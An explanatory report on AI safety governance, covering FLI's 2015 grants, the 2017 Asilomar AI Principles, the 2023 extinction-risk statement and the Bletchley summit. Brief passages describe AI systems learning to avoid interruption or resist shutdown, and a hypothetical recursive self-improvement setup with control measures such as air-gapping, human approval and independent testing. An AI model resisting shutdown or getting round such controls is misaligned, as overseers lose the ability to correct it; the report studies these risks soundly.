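| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | AI systems that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
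| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Systems that notice when a situation is beyond them | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Systems that act as a human overseer would have acted | $50,000 |

Most awards were small. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions then withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was behind most of the field's recent progress. The first large grant programme in AI safety therefore funded relatively little work on the kind of system that later made safety urgent.

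### What the grantees produced

By the end of 2016 the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). They published another 33 papers in 2017, according to the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018).

Some of this work followed the agenda closely. A system that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions if people keep interrupting it. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind described a way to prevent this. Owain Evans and colleagues worked on inferring what people want from what they do, taking into account that people are often ignorant or inconsistent.

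Other papers had a weaker connection to safety. Russell and a colleague published a method that lets a planning program look further ahead by treating similar situations as one. The method is useful, but it looks a lot like research on making AI more capable, which the call had excluded.

Open Philanthropy had the same worry about the programme in general. It wrote in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that it had become more concerned about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and thought nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the money. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement, which already took AI risk seriously, and Open Philanthropy thought these recipients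 would quite likely have done similar work without the grants.

Open Philanthropy made these judgments quickly and said it had little confidence in them. It also wasn't neutral, because it had helped pay for the programme, and one of its two main assessors, Daniel Dewey, had co-written the research agenda and helped run the competition. These ties gave it reasons to be generous, so its doubts deserve more weight than its praise.

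### Did the meeting make the field respectable?

The institute says it helped the movement for beneficial AI "go mainstream" in 2015. In *The AI Wars*, an article for the institute, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of 2015 and that this "changed quickly". She credited the meeting and the open letters, but also Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might be impossible to control.

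Some observers thought Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* mattered most. In the blog post *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter (2016) recalled a complaint from about mid-2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risks from AI. By 2016, he wrote, one of MIRI's talks was hard to tell apart from a talk by someone with mainstream affiliations. He attributed much of the shift to *Superintelligence*. But the book and the meeting were connected causes. Musk endorsed the book, Bostrom spoke in San Juan, and Musk's gift then paid for Bostrom's new centre.

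Progress in the technology was a third cause. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that researchers were raising these questions because deep learning and related methods had produced rapid gains in recognising images and speech after years of slow progress, which made distant effects on society suddenly seem close. He ran the Cambridge centre that helped to organise the meeting, so he had no obvious reason to play down its influence.

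Rough spending figures help to separate these causes. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014, and together spent $1.75 million. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and companies began doing some research themselves. In 2016 it reached perhaps $6.6 million, across more than 50 organisations.

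The grants contributed little to the growth in 2015, since most of the projects were due to start only that September. They contributed much more in 2016, when the Future of Life Institute spent about $2.2 million on research, a third of the estimated total. Its 37 awards probably account for many of the new organisations. AI Impacts, which produced these figures, was itself a grantee, but it attributes the 2015 growth mainly to others.

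One episode directly links the letter to greater respectability, which is harder to measure than money. A programme director at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then pressed for an NSF call for research proposals to include wording like the institute's. After this, Open Philanthropy thought academics like him might have more influence over public funders than it had expected. It also suspected a link between the publicity and a US military research programme on explainable AI, but had no evidence of one.

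Other events soon contributed to the same change. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists a new Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence in 2015. A centre at Berkeley for AI compatible with human interests followed in 2016, as did *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the timeline calls a landmark paper. Nobody can therefore say how much of the change would have happened without the meeting. The meeting probably brought it forward by showing AI researchers that the heads of their own laboratories and professional societies took the subject seriously. Even without the meeting, interest would probably have risen above its 2014 level, given how fast the technology was improving.

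### A letter that nobody could break

The 2015 letter has a thousand times as many signatories as the biologists' 1974 letter, but they did not call for any planned AI project to be delayed. The 2015 letter most resembles the part of the 1974 letter that requested a committee to study the hazards. The biologists also paused their riskiest experiments, while the AI researchers wanted safety research to proceed alongside all other AI work.

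The NIH had funded the risky experiments discussed at Asilomar, whereas the Future of Life Institute funded only safety research. The institute could tell its grantees what to study, but it had no control over the companies building more capable systems with their own money.

In December 2015, Musk and Sutskever, who had both signed the letter, helped found OpenAI, which set out to build highly capable AI and became a leading frontier AI developer. Founding the company was consistent with the letter.

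## How were the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles made, and what do they require?

The Puerto Rico letter had asked only for research. Two years later the Future of Life Institute tried to get the field to agree on how to develop AI. It held its second conference, "Beneficial AI 2017", from 5 to 8 January 2017 in the conference centre where the biologists had met. The participants produced 23 principles, most of them one sentence long.

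*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 155 participants, almost exactly the number in 1975. They included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Larry Page of Google, as well as economists, philosophers and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the sponsors. As in San Juan, the organisers published talks only with the speaker's consent.

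### The 90 per cent rule

The institute began drafting the principles before the conference. Its staff read earlier reports on AI, listed the views in them on how to manage the technology, and merged the ones that overlapped. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that this amounted to a "meta-analysis" of lists from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE. The institute then surveyed the people it had invited and heavily revised the list based on their answers.

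Small groups at the meeting went through the draft principles. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger's account, describes a lunch at which each table debated the wording. A Harvard professor calmly led the blogger's table to agreement, while other tables "did everything short of come to blows". The blogger, who considered most of the drafts "generic platitudes", found this funny. The groups added several new principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one.

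The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent supported. If everyone on the list answered, sixteen objectors could block a principle. This rule favours wording that few people object to.

The Future of Life Institute's account omits the rejected principles and losing versions, so what the participants dropped is unknown. The final text contains two likely signs of softening, though either wording could have been there from the first draft. Under one principle, AI systems should be verifiably safe only "where applicable and feasible". The principle on autonomous weapons does not call for a ban, although Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for one, attended the meeting.

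### The three groups

Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides the list into research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues.

| Group | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 5 | The goal and funding of research, links with policymakers, cooperation among researchers, race avoidance |
| Ethics and values | 13 | Safety, explaining failures and court decisions, designers' responsibility, human values, privacy, sharing the benefits, human control, autonomous weapons |
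| Longer-term issues | 5 | Capability caution, the importance of advanced AI, catastrophic risks, self-improving systems, superintelligence for the common good |

Nearly all the principles use "should". "Must" appears in only three, on personal data and liberty, on catastrophic risks, and on self-improving systems.

The principle on catastrophic risks uses the word "must", but it requires efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", and Lin thought everything would depend on how people defined "commensurate". He imagined a disaster with a probability of 0.000001 per cent. If it would kill eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 deaths, which might justify modest precautions. If one also counts a hundred trillion people who would otherwise have lived in the future, the expected toll is a million.

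### What would count as a breach?

Five of the principles look as if they could restrain a developer. The race avoidance principle reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, a critique for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) objected that no such standards existed yet. Until such standards are written, a company cannot fall short of them. There would be a clear breach only if developers first agreed on a set of tests and one of them then skipped the tests to release its model sooner.

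The pressure to cut corners was obvious in 2017. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) quoted Musk's warning that rivals would "crush" a company that did not race. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought the principle would be hard to police except "by people accepting the principle". The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the principle, now states that competition is already forcing the leading developers to cut corners, which would break it. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported that companies were also backing away from their own promises.

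Failure transparency means that if an AI system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why". Read strictly, a company breaks this principle whenever it releases a system whose errors nobody can explain. That would have ruled out most deep learning products because, as participants at the meeting kept pointing out, people cannot easily work out a network's reasons from the numbers inside it. Bartosch and colleagues concluded that some errors would always remain inexplicable, and they wanted state-controlled archives of source code and training data so investigators could at least look for a cause. Read loosely, the principle requires little more than good record-keeping. It also leaves open who should be able to find the cause, whereas the next principle, on AI in court decisions, requires an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit.

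The capability caution principle is that people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since experts disagree about those limits. Because it covers only assumptions, a developer could build any system without breaking it. The most likely breach would be an omission, such as skipping a test for a dangerous ability because staff were certain their next model could not have it.

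Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the list, told the institute that this principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Bartosch and colleagues thought the principle far too weak. They argued that if nobody knows whether powerful AI would be dangerous, states should agree on red lines in advance and enforce them. They are right that the principle lacks red lines, but one would almost certainly have failed the 90 per cent test.

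The weapons principle reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It doesn't specify who should avoid one. A race needs at least two sides, so a company could sell an autonomous weapon to one army and deny having started an arms race. Bartosch and colleagues noted that the principle does not outlaw the weapons, which they said at least six countries were already developing.

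Bartosch and colleagues nevertheless credited the principles with an early effect, a call by about 60 scientists from 30 countries to boycott KAIST, a South Korean research university that was working with the arms maker Hanwha. But they gave no evidence that the scientists were acting on the principles. Governments have moved slowly on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that ministers were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty.

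### A company that uses AI to do its AI research

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself, and the improved version repeats the process. The participants were unsure whether this would ever happen quickly. At a workshop just before the conference, one panel discussed whether to expect a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff". The principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

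Suppose a company uses a thousand copies of its best model to help develop the next one. The copies propose changes to the training method, write the code and run small experiments. Engineers use the best results to train a new model, which then takes over the research.

The company could argue that the principle does not apply. It designed the model as a general programming assistant, and each model improves its successor, never itself. Nobody has defined "rapidly" either. But the danger that worried the participants was a loop in which every generation speeds up the next, and this company has built one. If it accepts that the principle applies, it has to decide for itself what "strict" means. Following the biologists' idea of matching containment to risk, it might adopt these rules:

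- The copies work on computers with no internet connection, and cannot change their own permissions or reach the files that store the model.
- A person approves every large training run after reviewing what the copies have changed.
- Staff test each new model before it joins the research, using tests that the copies did not write, because a flawed model could pass its flaws on.
- The company decides in advance which test results or what speed of progress would halt the work, and gives someone outside the research team the power to halt it.

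The principle mentions none of these measures. A rival could have a manager skim a weekly summary of the copies' work and claim that this was strict, and an outsider could not point to any text that contradicted the claim. The NIH Guidelines, by contrast, specified the kind of room and bacteria a laboratory needed to clone rat DNA.

Some of the best control measures did not exist in 2017. Slate Star Codex describes a proposal for systems that treat their instructions as incomplete evidence of what people want. Such a system would have less reason to resist a shutdown, since the person switching it off might understand the goal better than the system does. The technical experts at the meeting thought this was possible, but only if researchers completely rebuilt reinforcement learning (training by reward).

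The vagueness was partly deliberate. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organisers, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the goal of "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools. Lin argued in the same article that norms can work without legal penalties. He said the United States had not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines but followed it for fear of condemnation. The example is weaker than it seems, because violations of a ban on a particular weapon are easier to identify than violations of a broad principle. By April Lin was less hopeful, and told Conn that "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if norms were the main line of defence.

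### Signatures and two resolutions

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). Gizmodo soon counted nearly 2,300, including 880 AI and robotics researchers and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The total is now 5,720. Signatories did not have to report on their later conduct, and the institute set up no procedure for enforcing or updating the principles.

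California gave the principles their most formal endorsement in 2018, when both houses of its legislature adopted a resolution supporting them, with no votes against. A member of the state assembly introduced a nearly identical resolution in June 2023. The official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), describes the principles as a useful framework but "not legally binding".

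The resolutions did not change that. A concurrent resolution records the shared opinion of the two houses; it is not a statute, and the governor does not sign it. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the 2023 resolution in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023). In it, the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values and tells the chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author. AGORA lists the resolution as enacted, but the resolution does not require companies to follow any of the 23 principles, gives no agency any powers, and sets no penalties.

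Nobody registered support for or opposition to the 2023 resolution, as one would expect for a measure that places no burden on anyone. The committee's analysis also listed bills that would have created real duties or new offices. By July 2023, two of them, on automated decision tools and on a state office for AI, had stalled in committee.

The Future of Life Institute soon wanted more than voluntary principles. Its *UK AI Safety Summit*, a set of recommendations for the British government's AI summit that November, called for binding law and said of the companies that "we cannot trust them to self-regulate".

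### Who defines the problem?

Some critics object less to the wording of the principles than to the kind of meeting that produced them. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) draws on earlier work by Ben Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, scholars of science and democracy who had criticised the 1975 conference as a model. On this view, when experts meet first, they choose the question, and they tend to choose one that experts can answer, such as how to make a technique safe. By the time the public hears of the discussion, it has moved past what the technique is for and who should profit from it, so citizens and regulators can only react. Hurlbut argued that in a democracy a shared idea of the public good should shape a technology, and that the people who stand to gain from it should not decide alone.

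The 1975 meeting gives this argument some support. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), wrote that the participants had considered "the means, not the ends", leaving out genetic intervention in humans and possible abuses of the research. They also left out biological weapons, which a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved.

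Even veterans of the 1975 conference had doubts about repeating it. Blue and Hogan report that many of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000, where participants agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had become too strong. In 2008 Paul Berg warned that once company scientists dominated a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-governance. By that standard AI was a poor candidate in 2017, because Google and IBM employees sat on the organising committee and company leaders helped word the principles meant to guide their companies.

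Blue and Hogan also argue that the meeting promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority, at the expense of people AI already harms. They wrongly put attendance at over 1,000 and wrongly list Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, as absent, although she appears in the group photograph. They also overstate how much the list focuses on the distant future, since 18 of the 23 principles fall outside the longer-term group.

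Their main point holds despite these errors. They name other researchers who did not attend, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, known for their work on racial and gender bias in AI systems. None of the 23 principles mentions discrimination or bias. The privacy principle covers data that people generate but not, as Bartosch and colleagues noticed, data that others collect about them. People who studied these harms might well have raised both gaps. According to Slate Star Codex, most participants were also American or European, and they realised they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

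In defence of the process, Aguirre told Gizmodo that the institute wanted a diverse group but also needed the knowledge of developers "who really understand what systems are being developed". The guest list was also broader than the one in 1975. The institute published the principles for discussion and invited two advocates of public involvement onto its podcast, but only in November 2017, ten months after the principles were written (Future of Life Institute, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, 2017).

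Berg argued that the 1975 meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. That is a good reason to let biologists decide how to seal a laboratory cabinet, but a much weaker reason to let AI researchers decide how to share the wealth that AI creates, which the 2017 principles also cover.

Another defence of the meeting is that it helped the experts themselves. According to Slate Star Codex, one speaker described a young researcher who had hidden his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest. A gathering of prestigious colleagues could break that taboo in a way that a public assembly probably could not. This justifies holding the meeting, but it does not give the participants special authority to write principles for everyone else.

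### Asilomar again, in 2025

Biotechnologists faced the same criticism when they planned the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. About 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar for the "Spirit of Asilomar" summit from 23 to 26 February 2025. Cobb, a historian of genetics who took part, reports that the organisers deliberately invited younger researchers, social scientists, activists, Indigenous people, and participants from China and the global South. Younger researchers made up a fifth of the participants and started some of the fiercest arguments.

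The participants discussed five themes, this time including biological weapons, and did not try to agree on a single text. They drafted nearly 30 statements, which they called "entreaties" so that people could endorse one without accepting every word. After three months of revision, the organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of the participants had endorsed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. In 2017 a tenth of the participants was roughly enough to block a principle. Minority views therefore had a much better chance of being published in 2025, but an endorsement from 30 people is weak evidence of what a field believes.

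The most detailed entreaty concerned AI in biotechnology. Its drafters had discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. The model's developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month of publication a user had put the virus data back and posted the altered model online. The entreaty suggested ranking such models by risk and restricting access accordingly, much as laboratories have ranked experiments since the 1970s.

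Wider participation did not settle whether the meeting was legitimate. During the meeting, campaigners and academics issued a statement challenging its right to propose policy, as reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). Kong (2025) called the participants a "collective bubble" in *On Trust*, one of the entreaties. Cobb notes that the participants barely discussed the genetic modification of human embryos, or experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though the organisers had wanted to cover the virus research. On the most divisive topics, such as using genetic engineering in conservation, the entreaties set out the arguments on each side without resolving them.

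## What did the 2023 statement on extinction risk achieve?

The best-known statement after the 23 principles of 2017 is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which consists of one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the statement on 30 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. In March, more than 1,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models, but few of them worked at the leading companies.

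David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement. He said that human extinction had been taboo in the field for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month so that he could speak more freely. The text then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed it.

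### Why one sentence?

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list dilutes the message. Researchers who want the government to license AI developers could sign this sentence alongside those who want only more money for safety research, even though they could not agree on a list of remedies. The statement also omits how likely extinction is, when it might happen and how AI would cause it, all of which experts disagree about.

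The other purpose was to create what the center calls "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A belief is common knowledge when many people share it and each knows that the others do. Suppose that half the members of a university department privately worry about extinction, but each assumes that the rest would laugh. They all keep quiet, which seems to confirm the assumption. The two academics at the 2017 conference who had hidden the same interest from each other were in this position. A public list of names shows such people that others share their concern, even if it changes nobody's mind about the risk. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concern only in private.

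The statement ranks reducing AI risk among the world's priorities. It doesn't claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, though readers often took it that way. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it, by the same reasoning as the fire insurance argument of 2015. The Center for AI Safety encouraged the stronger reading with the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

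### Who signed, and who did not

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release, and the center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The signatories included the heads of the three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI.

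Many signatories had been part of the earlier efforts. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had led the 2009 panel at Asilomar, and Jaan Tallinn had paid for the meeting in Puerto Rico. Götz Neuneck, co-chair of the Federation of German Scientists, which had published the harshest detailed critique of the 2017 principles, also signed. The list eventually included professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes. Signatures like the astronaut's show that the concern had spread, but they don't add to the technical case for it.

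The most prominent person not to sign was Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He had signed the mild 2015 letter. The day the new statement appeared, he wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. None of Meta's leaders signed, though at least two of its employees did.

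Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan (2023) criticised the statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power, and that the executives who had signed were best placed to do that.

### Attention and public opinion

The statement attracted attention. In a review of its year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) listed coverage that included reports by the BBC and Reuters and a story on the front page of the New York Times. The center also said that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the United States and Britain, and had made extinction risk an acceptable subject of public debate.

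The evidence it gave for the first claim is weak. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that his government was "looking very carefully" at the matter. The White House press secretary, when asked about the statement, replied that AI was powerful and that its risks had to be reduced first. Both replies show that politicians felt obliged to respond, but not that their thinking had changed. The president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full, unprompted, in her annual address to the European Parliament, which is better evidence that the subject had become respectable.

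It is harder to tell whether the public changed its mind. The center's press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, but that poll was conducted before the statement came out. A few days after publication, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 American adults whether they agreed with the statement. Nearly six in ten agreed and about a quarter disagreed. The message was popular, but the poll cannot show that the signatories had persuaded anyone, because the same people had not been asked beforehand.

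### The British summit

The strongest claim for the statement's influence is that it helped bring about the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit came after the statement, which at first sight suggests a connection.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement |
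| 7 June | The British government announces the summit |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the statement in a speech on AI |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place |

Observers at the time inferred from the sequence of events that warnings about extinction had prompted Sunak to act. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" him into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit, just after the statement.

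Sunak has given a different origin for the summit. In 2026 he said on *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the *Tools and Weapons* podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, that a visit from the three company heads had led to it. They warned him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that governments needed to prepare for its risks. The next day, he said, he told his staff that world leaders needed their own forum on AI. He did not mention the statement in this account.

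If he remembers correctly, he made the decision on 25 May, five days before the statement appeared. His account calls for some caution because he gave it three years later and now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, whose chief executive was at the meeting. But the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), issued on the day of the meeting, supports part of his account by listing "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

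TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) differs from Sunak's own account, in which his visitors raised the dangers of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak had surprised his visitors by turning the conversation to risk. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. However, the declaration had not yet been published. Sunak's office may have seen the text while it was circulating among the companies, in which case it helped to shape the meeting. Or the two sources may have merged a conversation in May with the news of the following week. The surviving accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

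After the statement came out, Rishi Sunak shared it on Twitter and said he wanted people "to be reassured", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* noted that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the previous week that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. It also mentioned the May meeting and talks among the G7 countries.

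Sunak used the warning again that day in a Sky News interview. LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) quotes him as saying that "the creators themselves" had spoken of risks on that scale. He evidently cared more about who had signed than how many.

Sunak (2023) made the same argument more carefully in October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He read out the whole statement and said that when so many developers warned of such risks, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". He also called the loss of human control an unlikely, extreme case, told people not to lose sleep over it, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen.

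Sunak's representative for the summit, Matt Clifford, gave MPs another explanation a week after it ended. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford said Sunak had acted because existing systems had surprised their makers and far more expensive ones were due in 2024. Clifford expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the new models and said nobody could predict what they would be able to do.

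Officials credited the statement with giving them a public reason to hold the summit, but none credited it with the idea. Sunak would probably have called a summit without the statement, though he might have found it harder to justify one devoted to safety. The Center for AI Safety also had a more direct way to influence the summit, as a technical adviser to the British task force preparing its scientific sessions.

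The warning also did not commit Sunak to any particular policy. In the Sky News interview in June 2023, he said that regulation was important. By October, he was saying that the answer was "not to rush to regulate". Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, reports that he said in November 2025 that the right thing was not to regulate. He could take all three positions without contradicting the sentence he had quoted, because it contains no instructions for governments.

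### Did the signatories speak for their field?

The list of signatories shows who agreed with the statement, but not how many people saw it and declined to sign. Finding that out requires a survey that starts from the whole field. The largest was conducted a few months after the statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at one or more of six leading venues. Its lead author, Katja Grace, also wrote the 2015 study of the Asilomar conference.

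Three random groups of respondents each received a different version of the survey's question about extinction. All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% |
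| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% |

Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. The typical researcher thus thought a catastrophe unlikely, but gave it a probability that people take seriously in other fields. The figures cover "disempowerment", which could leave everyone alive, as well as extinction, whereas the 2023 statement mentions only extinction.

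The answers also seem rather unreliable. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the outcome cannot be more likely in the second version of the question than in the first. Yet the median answer to the second was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but a gap that large suggests that many respondents were guessing and that the wording influenced them. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worried about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

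About 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did. This result is closer to what the statement asserts than any estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and a majority of that size supports the signatories' claim to speak for more than a fringe. It does not show a consensus that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, because safety research covers much besides extinction.

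An earlier survey suggests that the statement revealed opinions rather than changing them. In 2022 Grace's group received 738 replies from researchers who had published at two major conferences, and the medians for the first two versions of the question were already 5 and 10 per cent. The later sample covered more venues, so the comparison is imperfect, but there is no sign of a jump in concern after May 2023. The statement did not need to cause one to succeed, because its organisers wanted to create common knowledge of a concern that they believed people already had but were hiding.

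*Why do experts disagree on existential risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a smaller study, examined the reasons behind such views. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Since this is among the main arguments for expecting a loss of control, many experts on both sides seem to have formed their opinions without studying the case closely. Expertise in building AI is therefore an imperfect guide to its long-term dangers, and the signatures are weaker evidence of those dangers than the signatories' scientific reputations would suggest.

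### The objection about present harms

Many critics complained that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and false information. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation that studies automated decisions, accepts that long-term risks deserve thought. It objects that longtermism and effective altruism, the schools of thought most concerned with these risks, receive "outsized resources" despite serious gaps when applied to politics and society.

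When the statement was published, Hendrycks replied that regulators could also deal with "urgent, ongoing harms." The center's press release called for action on misinformation and malicious use. The summit offers some support for his view. Its agenda included sessions on bias, discrimination and interference in elections, and Clifford told MPs that he considered an unacceptably biased system a safety risk. But Clifford also conceded that the summit had concentrated on safety and that the range of AI's possible harms extended far beyond catastrophe.

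Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present effects on society or its benefits. All then rated their concern about various risks. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, and participants in every group worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

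This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of extinction leaves less for discrimination. It is weaker evidence about governments, which do have limited staff, money and parliamentary time. A minister can care about both problems and still give one of them the only available slot for a bill. AlgorithmWatch's complaint is about competition for government resources, which a survey of readers cannot measure.

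Funding ties give that complaint some support. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had supported the 2015 safety grants, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, and its co-chief executive had both signed the statement. Critics feared that the fellows would crowd out other concerns. The placements show that people worried about catastrophe had gained access to lawmakers, but showing that this reduced access for people with other concerns would require a record of bills dropped or delayed.

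### Did the companies benefit?

There are three arguments for suspecting that the statement served the companies. A warning that a product might cause human extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Rules against extreme risks may favor large companies, which can afford to comply, over smaller rivals. And an executive who worries in public about the distant future may face fewer questions about what the company is doing now.

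The argument about rules has the most evidence. Two weeks before the statement, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the risks justified government intervention, and he supported licences for the makers of the largest models. Licensing could protect OpenAI from new competitors, but it could also restrain OpenAI, and Altman's support does not show which effect he wanted. The statement did not propose licences, so the objection applies more to what the executives asked for elsewhere than to the sentence they signed.

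The companies also did not all see their interests in the same way. Meta had as much reason as its rivals to advertise the power of AI, but its leaders did not sign. Company interest also cannot explain the many academics who signed, or Hinton, who gave up his job at Google before warning the public. Leaving that job is better evidence of sincerity than an executive's signature, which required no sacrifice.

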